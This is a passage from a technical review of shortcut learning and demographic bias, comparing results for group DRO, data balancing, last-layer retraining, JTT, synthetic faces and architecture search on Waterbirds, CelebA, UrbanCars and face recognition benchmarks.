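Group DRO with ordinary settings helped only somewhat on Waterbirds and not at all on CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

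| Settings | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Stop after one pass | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With the usual settings, the networks classified almost every training picture correctly, including the rare ones, so every group's loss was close to zero and group DRO had little to correct. A strong penalty or an early stop keeps the network from fitting every picture. Ordinary training then makes its mistakes in the rare groups, while group DRO spreads them more evenly. This is why the same penalty made group DRO much better and ordinary training much worse. The result supports Raginsky's reply to LeCun that what a network learns depends on the data, objective and training algorithm together.

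Small groups are also easier to overfit, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

With every method tuned, ordinary training reached 63.7% on Waterbirds, reweighting 88.0% and group DRO 91.4%. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Group DRO's average accuracy was lower than ordinary training's, by 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 2 points on CelebA.

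### How well simple balancing does

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. They selected the best by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a group of pictures set aside for choosing settings.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) |
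|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 |
| Subsample categories | 82.4 | 79.9 |
| Reweight categories | 86.1 | 82.9 |
| Subsample groups | 89.1 | 85.6 |
| Reweight groups | 87.6 | 84.3 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 |

On these two collections, the last three methods differed by no more than the variation between runs, so group DRO had no clear advantage over subsampling, which discards pictures. Group DRO did much better on one of two text benchmarks in the same study, but it was far slower, taking a median of 39 minutes per pass through the data compared with 5 for subsampling.

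Balancing the categories alone achieved little. The Waterbirds dataset has over three times as many landbirds as waterbirds, but equalising their numbers still leaves 95% of each kind on its usual background. LeCun's remedy therefore has to apply to the groups.

The results also supported the theory about weights. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only networks with a weak penalty and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting but only 1.5 for subsampling, averaged over the two image and two text benchmarks.

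The most surprising figure is the 85.5% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, since Sagawa and colleagues had reached only 63.7% even after tuning. That gap is larger than any between methods in Idrissi and colleagues' table, and their wider search for settings probably explains much of it. But the search relied on group labels in the validation set. When they instead chose settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Hooker is right that training settings affect groups differently, but a team still needs group labels to find the good settings.

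### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. A network might therefore misclassify a waterbird in a forest because its earlier layers never learned to recognise the bird, or because its last layer gives the forest too much weight.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguished between these explanations by testing networks on images of birds on plain grey backgrounds.

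| Training pictures | Worst group, ordinary test (%) | Worst group, grey background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even a network trained without any images of waterbirds on land recognised the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. It had learned the intended feature but gave it too little weight.

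The remedy therefore takes little computation. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network in the ordinary way on all the data, discard its last layer, and freeze the rest. They fit a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from every group, using a penalty that reduces reliance on unhelpful features. They repeat this with ten random balanced sets and average the results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on each.

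The balanced pictures came from the validation set. Reusing training pictures worked less well, perhaps because the network had already fitted them. Based on the proportions Sagawa and colleagues give, the Waterbirds validation set should contain about 140 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, so some of the advantage over subsampling may come from the additional examples of this rare group.

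The networks had also started from ImageNet weights, so they may have learned about birds before this training. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on joined pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, in which a digit predicts the label of a second image. A new last layer could usually classify the second image, even in some networks that had relied entirely on the digit. The exception was when the digit always matched the label and the second image was a photograph of a car or truck.

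Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, describes a clearer failure of last-layer retraining. Alavi trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each agreed with the label 95% of the time. Retraining the whole network on pictures with randomised shortcuts gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%, but retraining only the last layer gave 19.0%, apparently because the network had never learned to represent the animals well.

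Retraining only the last layer partly reduces texture bias. When Kirichenko and colleagues did this to an ImageNet network using stylised pictures, its shape bias rose from 21% to 34%, far short of the 81% that comes from training the whole network on them. On medical images, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, conclude that last-layer retraining can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations.

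### Groups that nobody has labelled

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses a network's mistakes to look for rare groups. Engineers first train a network briefly, so that it learns mainly the shortcut, and collect the training pictures it gets wrong. If the network has learned to identify waterbirds by the water behind them, its mistakes will include most of the waterbirds on land. The engineers then train a second network on a set that repeats the misclassified pictures many times.

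The method needs no attribute labels for the training pictures, but someone must decide how long to train the first network. If training goes on too long, the network memorises the rare pictures and no longer gets them wrong. Engineers normally choose the training length using a validation set that has group labels. Idrissi and colleagues found that, even with such labels, JTT was no better than well-tuned ordinary training on Waterbirds (85.6%) and possibly worse on CelebA (75.6%).

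Approximate labels can still be useful. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with a label for lipstick instead of gender, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. This produced 64 groups, but group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training.

Every method needs some outside information. If every waterbird in a collection is on water and every landbird on land, nothing in the pictures or labels indicates which feature is the shortcut. Alavi cites a general result of this kind by Lin and colleagues.

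### Two shortcuts at once

Li and colleagues found that suppressing one shortcut can increase reliance on another, so they called their study *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, after the fairground game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They measured how far accuracy drops when the background, the object or both are misleading. The appendix gives these figures, averaged over six runs. The first column is average accuracy with the groups in their training proportions, and the others are drops in percentage points.

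| Training on UrbanCars | Average accuracy (%) | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT, first network trained for one pass | 95.9 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 37.6 |
| JTT, first network trained for two passes | 94.6 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Last-layer ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

After one pass, JTT reduced the harm from misleading backgrounds but slightly increased the harm from misleading objects. After two passes, it increased the harm from backgrounds and reduced the harm from objects, both by larger amounts. Both versions still improved accuracy on the hardest cars, where both cues mislead, from about 28% to 58% after one pass and 43% after two.

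Alavi's theory explains how both can happen. Suppose a classifier adds up three clues, each weighted by the logarithm of its odds of being right. The car's shape indicates the right class 90% of the time, so it counts for ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. The background and the nearby object each do so 95% of the time, so each counts for 2.9. An urban car on a forest road beside a fire hydrant scores 2.2 − 2.9 + 2.9 = 2.2, and the classifier gets it right. If training then teaches the classifier to ignore the nearby object, the same picture scores 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, and the classifier gets it wrong. The background still has the same weight, but the hydrant no longer cancels it out.

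A wider gap therefore does not prove that the network relies more on the remaining shortcut. Alavi also proves that, in this linear model, neutralising another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in particular groups. A test on Waterbirds with an added watermark fitted this prediction. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds with only a misleading watermark, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

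Shortcuts don't always interact this way. *MiMu* (2025), a study of transformers, reports that performance with several shortcuts present often falls between the performance with each one alone. In Stojnić and colleagues' experiment, suppressing JPEG traces also reduced the camera's influence.

The last-layer ensemble in the table is Li and colleagues' own remedy. They make extra training pictures by swapping the background or the object, then train a separate last layer for each kind of change and one for the original pictures. Another small classifier predicts which kind of picture it has been given. The method requires knowing the types of shortcut but not labelling them in each picture. When they froze the earlier layers, the drop in accuracy with both cues misleading was 43.3 points instead of 5.9, so most of the improvement on UrbanCars depended on changing the features those layers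 produce.

### Training a network to look at the object

Another approach guides the network with an outline of the object in each training picture instead of a group label. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel tested several ways of doing this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (November 2026). They pasted small pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background linked to the label, or a colour cast over the whole picture. They used a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and a transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

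Two of the methods use an explanation map, which estimates how much each pixel affected the network's answer. One penalises the network when the map marks pixels outside the object as important, and the other trains the network so that the map matches the object's outline. Another method changes the data by adding training images that show only the object.

On test pictures with random shortcuts, training on the isolated object improved accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.6 for the methods that shape the explanation map. The map methods made the explanations look better, raising the share of importance inside the object by up to 14 points. A network can therefore learn to produce better-looking explanations without much change in how it classifies pictures. The transformer showed the same general pattern, though it had less room to improve. These gains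 may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose each method's strength based on its accuracy on the test with random shortcuts.

Isolating the object worked best against the corner square and strongly linked backgrounds. It worked less well against the colour cast, which also covers the object. Outlining the object would also help little against a shortcut such as gender in CelebA, which is visible in the face itself.

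Guiding a model's attention worked better in a study of robots. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, trained robot-control models to direct their attention to the robot and the objects needed for a task. In a simulated coffee-making task with irrelevant objects on the table, one model's success rate rose from 58% to 85%. Guiding attention may have worked better because attention is part of how these models process a picture, while an explanation map is computed from the network afterwards. But the robot tests added unfamiliar clutter rather than reversing a known shortcut, so the two results are not directly comparable.

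### Current results and how far they carry over

Alavi's November 2026 comparison includes some of the best results so far. All the methods used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 |
| JTT | Yes | 80.6 | 71.2 | 49.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 |
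| Last-layer retraining | Yes | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 |
| ShortcutProbe | No | 85.6 | 88.5 | 82.4 |
| Exact edits | No | 94.0 | 94.1 | not possible |
| Edits by an image generator | No | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 |

The exact edits are also a data intervention, since they replace the background or the second object while keeping the label. They perform best on both constructed datasets, even though they need no group labels. But they are possible only because researchers assembled those images from separate parts, and no one can change the gender in a CelebA photograph as cleanly.

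An image generator, a more realistic substitute, performed much worse. It often left the shortcut in place on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. Edits can also damage the object without changing the label, which introduces label errors. In the watermark experiment, Alavi deliberately swapped the bird but not the label in 5% of the edited pictures. These label errors reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background was randomised.

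The benchmarks are also easier than most practical problems in other ways. Sagawa and colleagues point out that the Waterbirds validation set is more balanced than the training set, whereas a team that set aside some of its own data would have few rare examples for choosing settings. Pasted pictures may also look unnatural, so *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) supplements Waterbirds and UrbanCars with pictures in which a generator blends object and background, and with natural photographs of animals against misleading backgrounds.

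In practice, these experiments most closely match problems like Zech and colleagues' pneumonia data, where the hospital was recorded for every X-ray. Often, though, nobody has recorded the relevant attribute or even thought of it. Li and colleagues discovered that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to all the test pictures, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

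## Experiments that change who is in the training images

In Waterbirds, researchers could balance each kind of bird across the two backgrounds, but face recognition has no such pair of labels. The network usually learns to identify the person in each training photograph, with a separate category for each of several thousand people, and then has to compare photographs of people who were not in the training set. The main worry is therefore sampling bias, such as having few women in the training photographs.

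In NIST's tests, Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that a network's accuracy depends on whose faces it trains on. Researchers who assemble their own training sets can check whether representing groups equally makes a network equally accurate on each group.

### Five ratios of men to women

Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, drew five training sets from MS1MV2, a collection of about 5.8 million photographs from the web. Each set contained about 22,500 people and 1.9 million pictures, and only the share of women differed. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each set and tested it on MORPH, a collection of mugshot-style photographs. The table gives the percentage of same-person pairs of photographs of white people that each network accepted, at a threshold that allows one false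 match in 100,000 comparisons.

| Women in the training set | Men (%) | Women (%) | Men's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50 | 94.94 | 4.56 |
| 25% | 99.21 | 96.51 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 99.24 | 97.45 | 1.79 |
| 75% | 98.59 | 97.57 | 1.02 |
| All | 90.91 | 97.71 | −6.80 |

When trained on equal numbers of women and men, the network still missed 2.55% of women's pairs and 0.76% of men's. The training set with 75% women gave the smallest gap on this group of test pictures and on the three others. But the gap shrank mostly because results for men worsened by 0.65 points, while results for women improved by 0.12. Albiero and colleagues trained each network only once, so the improvement for women could be due to chance.

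As women's share of the training set rose from zero to 50%, the share of women's pairs that the network missed fell by about half, from 5.06% to 2.55%. Adding more women after that hardly helped, and even the network trained only on women missed 2.29% of women's pairs. The network trained only on men, by contrast, missed 0.50% of men's pairs, so a shortage of women in the data can't explain all of the gap between the sexes.

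The figures in the table come from models trained with a margin loss, which requires the correct person's score to exceed the other candidates' scores by a set amount. Training on the same balanced set with ordinary cross-entropy gave 94.5% for men and 88.7% for women. Switching to the margin loss narrowed the gap by four points, whereas raising the share of women from 50% to 75% narrowed it by less than one.

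The loss function determined whether balancing helped. The full MS1MV2 collection has about 59,600 men and 22,500 women. Discarding 37,000 men to equalise the numbers raised women's score from 83.1% to 88.4% with cross-entropy, but lowered it slightly with the margin loss, from 99.4% to 99.1%. With the margin loss, the network apparently learned something from images of the extra men that also helped it recognise women.

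These percentages appear to use a separate threshold for each sex, the practice that NIST criticises for hiding differences in false matches.

### Hair, lighting and resemblance

If equal numbers of women and men in the training images don't give equal results, the remaining difference may lie in the test photographs. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of work at two American universities, describes how Albiero's team later measured how much of each cropped picture shows the face rather than hair, neck or background. In most mugshots, the face filled 25–45% of the picture for women and 45–70% for men. Women's hairstyles more often cover the ears and sides of the face, and their faces tend to be smaller.

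The team then masked the parts of the picture where women's faces rarely appear, and paired each woman's picture with a man's picture that showed nearly the same area of face. Without retraining, the false non-match rate for Black and white women fell to the men's level or slightly below it. The gap also narrowed among Asian people. Masking mainly removes information about men, so it explains the gap without making women easier to recognise. A passport office might make women easier to recognise by asking people to pull their hair back.

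Women still had more false matches. When the team grouped pictures of different people by similarity, the women's pictures merged into clusters sooner than the men's. According to the review, this means that women's faces are inherently more alike, but the evidence does not establish that. The network that measured similarity was trained on a collection with far more men than women, so it may have learned too few of the details that distinguish women from one another. Networks trained on equal numbers of men and women still separated women less well, which is evidence against that explanation but does not rule it out. Repeating the clustering with a network trained only on women would be a better test.

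The review also covers two explanations with little support. One experiment compared pairs of pictures of different Black men that scored high enough to risk a false match with pairs that had ordinary scores. Dark skin was about as common in both groups, but almost none of the men had skin in the two lightest categories, so the comparison covers a limited range of skin tones. In another experiment, researchers matched 464 pictures of men with 464 pictures of women on the ratio of face width to height, and the gap between the sexes did not change.

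Lighting has clearer effects. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) compared Black and white American women using pairs of mugshots of the same woman. White women's pairs tended to get lower similarity scores, which makes false non-matches more likely. They measured the gap by d′, the difference between the two groups' average scores relative to how widely the scores vary.

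They selected the 1,000 pairs from each group whose two pictures were closest in brightness, and the gap shrank by 46.8%. In another test, they kept only pairs in which at least one picture had pixels clustered around several levels of brightness rather than just one, and the gap shrank by 57.6%. Scores rose for both groups, but more for white women. Many of the excluded pictures of white women were overexposed. In 40% of them, at least a quarter of the skin on the face was almost pure white.

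This experiment changed only the test pictures, so it supports better photography as a remedy, not different training data. It also kept only a few thousand pairs out of more than 100,000 and left out pairs of different women. In earlier work by the same group, strangers were more likely to match when both pictures were too dark or both were too bright, which suggests that lighting matters for those pairs too.

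### Eighty-nine racial mixtures

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, varied race instead of sex. They took pictures from BUPT-Balancedface, which sorts people into four categories: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They built 89 training sets, each with 5,000 people and 18 pictures per person, that differed only in their mix of categories. They then tested how well the trained systems could tell whether two pictures showed the same person, using 6,000 pairs from each category. Guessing would score 50%.

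They measured bias as the variance of the four accuracies, which is the average squared distance from their mean. The table shows results for some of the mixtures with ArcFace, a margin loss.

| Training faces | African (%) | Asian (%) | Caucasian (%) | Indian (%) | Mean (%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| 30% African, others equal | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
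| All African | 78.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 8.8 |
| All Caucasian | 66.5 | 73.1 | 84.2 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 40.9 |
| Half African, half Caucasian | 76.4 | 72.9 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 15.2 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 0.6 |

With the balanced set, accuracy was still nine points higher for Caucasian faces than for African and Asian ones. The set with 25% African and 75% Asian faces gave the most equal results of all 89, but accuracy was lower for every group than with the balanced set, so variance alone is a poor basis for choosing training data. Training on African faces alone is a stronger counterexample to balancing, because it gave a higher mean accuracy and a lower variance than the balanced set. Accuracy still fell slightly for Asian faces and by 3.4 points for Caucasian ones.

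The advantage of the set with 30% African faces is less certain. Three neighbouring mixtures, with about 28% African faces, had variances between 9.3 and 12.2, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

Gwilliam and colleagues also compared four loss functions, training a ResNet-50 with each on one category of faces at a time. With ArcFace, accuracy on African faces was 85.5% after training on African faces and 58.6% after training on Asian ones, a difference of 27 points. Among networks trained on African faces, accuracy was 12 points higher with the best loss function than with the worst. The researchers conclude that data is "clearly the determining factor" for both accuracy and fairness.

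That supports LeCun's emphasis on data, but the result depends on comparing extreme training sets. In the 22 mixtures closest to equal shares, where each category made up between 23% and 30% of the people, accuracy on African faces ranged only from 71.3% to 73.8%. A company whose data are already roughly balanced might gain more from a better loss function, as in the experiment with men and women. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so the comparison doesn't measure how much architecture matters.

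Networks trained on Asian faces recognised Asian faces with 71.8% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for networks trained on African faces and 76.4% for those trained on Caucasian faces. This is hard to reconcile with the results of the Chinese algorithms in NIST's tests. The framing of the pictures may explain it, because the face often filled much more of the frame in the Asian and Indian training pictures than in the test pictures. The African and Caucasian training pictures were more like the test pictures. So it would also be wrong to conclude that African faces are inherently better training material.

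Gwilliam and colleagues reply that if framing had only disturbed the effect of balance, an even split between African and Caucasian faces should have been the fairest mixture, and it was not. This rules out a simple version of the explanation, but framing could still affect how useful each category's pictures were. The researchers also warn that the collection puts everyone into one of four categories, sometimes regardless of how they identify.

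### People who fit the categories loosely

Balancing a dataset by including the same number of people for each label treats any two people with the same label as contributing equally. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) replaced the four labels with scores. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a picture belongs to each category, then averaged the results over each person's pictures. Someone labelled Asian might score 0.95 for that category or only 0.4.

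To balance the data, a program repeatedly finds the category whose members have the lowest average score for their own label and removes that category's lowest-scoring person. Another version adds up the scores of each person's pictures instead of averaging them, so it tends to keep people with many pictures. The table compares this version with removing the same number of people at random. Spread is the standard deviation of the four accuracies.

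| Training set | African (%) | Asian (%) | Caucasian (%) | Indian (%) | Mean (%) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28,000 people | 93.4 | 94.2 | 96.7 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 1.39 |
| 24,500, removed at random | 93.2 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 1.39 |
| 24,500, removed by score | 94.0 | 94.3 | 96.2 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 0.97 |

Compared with training on everyone, removing people by score raised accuracy for African faces by 0.6 points and lowered it for Caucasian faces by 0.5, without reducing the average. But a third version, which tried to equalise each category's total score, gave a spread of 1.33 at this size, hardly better than random removal.

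Neto and colleagues removed half of the people labelled African from the training images. Accuracy on African test faces was 92.8% when they kept the half with the highest scores, 91.9% when they kept a random half and 90.0% when they kept the half with the lowest scores. The number of people was the same each time, so the number of people in a group is a poor measure of how well the data represent that group.

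A high score means only that the classifier could easily categorise a person. People with mixed ancestry may score low for every category, and removing their images from training could make the network perform worse on them. The test would probably not show this, because it uses the same four categories.

### Balanced labels and unlabelled clues

Balancing is harder when the task is to recognise what people are doing or what is around them. In imSitu, a collection of pictures of activities, women appear cooking twice as often as men. An earlier study found that a model trained on these pictures predicted cooking for women three times as often as for men. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested whether balancing each label by gender prevents such exaggeration.

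They measured it by how easily another program could guess the gender of the person in a picture. Model leakage is how often the program guesses correctly from the model's output alone, for example its scores for "handbag" and "skateboard". Dataset leakage is how often it succeeds using the true labels instead. Real models make mistakes, so for a fair comparison the researchers added random errors to the true labels until they were only as accurate as the model. At accuracy a:

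amplification = model leakage(a) − dataset leakage(a)

An amplification of zero means that the model's predictions reveal no more about gender than equally accurate labels with random errors. Wang and colleagues applied the measure to imSitu and to COCO, a collection of pictures labelled by the everyday objects in them. They then discarded pictures until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and women.

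| Training data | Pictures | Dataset leakage, adjusted (%) | Model leakage (%) | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 60.53 | 70.46 | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 52.85 | 63.22 | 10.37 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 56.46 | 76.93 | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 53.20 | 74.83 | 21.63 |

Balancing reduced how much the models revealed about gender, particularly on COCO. But it also reduced how much the labels revealed, so the difference between the two barely changed. Discarding so many pictures made the models worse at the task.

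Wang and colleagues suggest that the models use clues that nobody labelled, such as children in pictures of cooking. Suppose a collection has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, with 200 of each cooking. Children appear with 120 of the women who are cooking and 200 of the women who aren't, but with 80 of the men who are cooking and 40 of the men who aren't. Cooking is equally common among women and men, but 45% of pictures with children show cooking, compared with 13% of those without. A model that used only the presence of children would predict cooking with an average probability of 23% for women and 17% for men, although the true rate is 20% for both.

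Wang and colleagues' tests with obscured pictures support this. Covering people's faces reduced amplification on COCO only from 9.93 to 9.29 points. Blacking out the whole person left 5.96 points, which suggests that many of the clues to gender are in clothes and bodies, but some are in the surroundings and the outline of the blacked-out area. Balancing these clues would require labelling them all. The researchers had more success when they changed the model's training to discourage it from encoding gender.

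The measure may exaggerate the effect, because the guessing program received graded scores from the model but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset. A score of 0.2 for "handbag" can help the program guess gender even when the model correctly predicts that there is no handbag, so this kind of leakage does not necessarily lead to wrong answers.

### Artificial faces in chosen proportions

An image generator can produce as many faces from each demographic group as a team wants. In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) trained a program that takes a chosen age, race and sex and generates the list of numbers a face recognition network uses to represent a person's identity. They trained it on about 50,000 such lists that they had extracted from photographs of real people. An existing generator, Arc2Face, turned each new list into pictures of a face.

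One face recognition experiment compared a network trained on SynthFaces, a collection of 500,000 generated pictures of 10,000 artificial people, with networks trained on two earlier artificial collections. The measure of bias was the false non-match rate of the worst-off racial group divided by the overall rate, so 1 would mean perfect equality. Averaged over five standard tests with real faces, the ratio was 1.10 for SynthFaces and 1.28 and 1.53 for the other two. On a test set balanced by race and sex, the ratios were closer together, at 1.01, 1.10 and 1.06 in the same order.

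The ratios are weak evidence that balance caused the difference. The SynthFaces network was larger than at least one of the networks it was compared with, and the collections came from different generators. Karpukhin and colleagues acknowledge that its overall accuracy was lower. Lower accuracy can make such a ratio look better. If a network missed 80% of all genuine pairs, no group's miss rate could be more than 1.25 times the overall rate, because no group can miss more than 100% of its pairs. A cleaner test would use the same generator to make a balanced and an unbalanced set, then train the same network on each.

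Artificial faces can also reproduce gaps in the real data used to make them. Karpukhin and colleagues found that artificial people who were too similar to one another mostly belonged to combinations of age and race that were rare among the real faces. The generator had produced the requested number of people from those groups, but with less variety. Removing the near-duplicates and faulty pictures then made the age groups less equal.

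Asking Flux.2, a general image generator, for faces of different ages, races and sexes made its output much more balanced than a generic request did, but the faces resembled one another slightly more. A recognition network needs examples of how people within a group differ, so balancing the groups is of limited use if the faces within each group look alike.

In *Beyond Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 collections of artificial face images. They analyzed four ethnic groups and found that the artificial data inherited only limited biases, which could be reduced by controlling what the generator produces.

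### Consent and the cost of more faces

Collecting more real faces raises problems of consent and privacy that accuracy figures don't measure. The largest training sets came from the web, mostly without the explicit consent of the people in them, and European privacy law and a law in Illinois now protect facial data. Borsukiewicz and colleagues list 16 well-known collections of real faces, ten of which are no longer available from their makers, although copies often still circulate. MS1MV2, which Albiero and colleagues used, is a cleaned version of one of the ten. If a group is under-represented, adding real faces also means collecting more photographs of the people the system currently serves worst.

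Artificial faces reduce this problem but don't necessarily remove it. Arc2Face learned from 42 million web photographs of about two million people, so SynthFaces still depends on their pictures. Karpukhin and colleagues checked that their artificial people did not closely resemble the real people whose faces trained their identity generator, but they don't claim a formal guarantee of privacy.

Using only data from people who consented has so far greatly reduced accuracy. Microsoft's DigiFace-1M contains new faces that a graphics program rendered from scans of 511 people who had agreed to take part. Networks trained on half a million of these images averaged 83.5% on five standard tests, compared with 94.7% for networks trained on a similar number of real web photographs. The best artificial collection of that size reached 94.1%, but its makers have not released it.

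Teams that ask for consent may not always need to recruit more people. Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people from each racial category and ten pictures of each person, then added 12,500 pictures to one category. These were either five more pictures of each person already in that category or ten pictures each of 1,250 new people. Adding pictures of the same people improved accuracy more in all but one comparison.

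## Experiments that keep the data and change the model

Balancing the training faces by sex or race did not give equal results, so some researchers have kept the faces fixed and changed the network, the training objective or the rule for deciding whether a similarity score counts as a match. Their experiments test LeCun's claim that the choice between generic architectures does not bias a system towards certain types of people.

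### Twenty-nine architectures on the same faces

*Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the strongest statement of the opposite view, that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". The researchers trained 29 existing architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, on gender-balanced parts of two collections of web photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2. They tried each architecture with 9 to 13 combinations of loss, optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) and learning rate (the size of the adjustments), for 355 training runs in all.

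The test was a search. For each test photograph, the researchers looked for the most similar other photograph according to the network, and counted an error if it showed someone else. They also gave each photograph a rank, which is the number of photographs of other people that come before the first one of the right person. A correct answer has a rank of 0. Their main measure of unfairness compares the average ranks:

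rank disparity = |average rank for men − average rank for women|

If the average is 0.3 for men and 0.5 for women, the rank disparity is 0.2. A single rank can be in the hundreds, so a few very bad photographs can dominate the average.

The most accurate networks were not reliably the fairest. Among networks with an error below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. The number of weights did not correlate significantly with any of the fairness measures. A team that chooses a network by accuracy alone may therefore choose one that is less fair than necessary.

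This is good evidence that something other than the balance of the training set affects fairness, but weaker evidence that the architecture does, because the loss, optimiser and learning rate also varied between runs. The best combination of these settings differed between architectures. Two families of architecture, DPN and ReXNet, gave some of the best trade-offs between error and disparity on both datasets, while three others did so only on CelebA. When Dooley and colleagues retrained the best networks with three random seeds, some, such as VoVNet and DenseNet, gave very different results each time.

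### Searching for a fairer network

The researchers then searched for a better design, starting from the Dual Path Network (DPN), which had the lowest error on both collections. Its basic block performs three operations in a row. Each operation could be a convolution with a window 1, 3 or 5 pixels wide, and a step that rescales the values could come before it, after it or not at all. That gives nine options per operation and 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible blocks.

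A search program chose a block, one of three margin losses, one of three optimisers and a learning rate. It trained the resulting network, measured its error and rank disparity, and used the results to choose the next combination.

On VGGFace2, the new network had an error of 3.66% and a rank disparity of 0.23, compared with 3.56% and 0.27 for the DPN, so it was slightly fairer and very slightly less accurate. An appendix gives the DPN's error as 3.98%, which would make the new network better on both measures. The researchers also report the ratio of men's errors to women's, which implies that even with the new network, one sex had at least 1.6 times the error rate of the other.

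Even this modest gain can't be credited to the architecture alone, because the search also changed the training settings. It tended to select the same loss, CosFace, and could pick learning rates that the researchers had not tried on the original DPN. A fair test would train each network with the other's settings. The gain also depended on the choice of search program, since two others produced networks with rank disparities of 0.41 and 0.60, both worse than the original DPN's.

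The most striking result comes from CelebA, where the researchers combined their networks with label flipping, a method that deliberately mislabels some training photographs of the sex that the network recognises better.

| Trained on CelebA | Error (%) | Rank disparity | Error with flipped labels (%) | Rank disparity with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network 000 | 3.25 | 2.18 | 5.20 | 0.03 |
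| New network 010 | 4.14 | 2.27 | 12.27 | 5.46 |
| New network 680 | 3.22 | 1.96 | 12.42 | 4.50 |
| ArcFace baseline | 11.30 | 4.60 | 13.56 | 2.70 |

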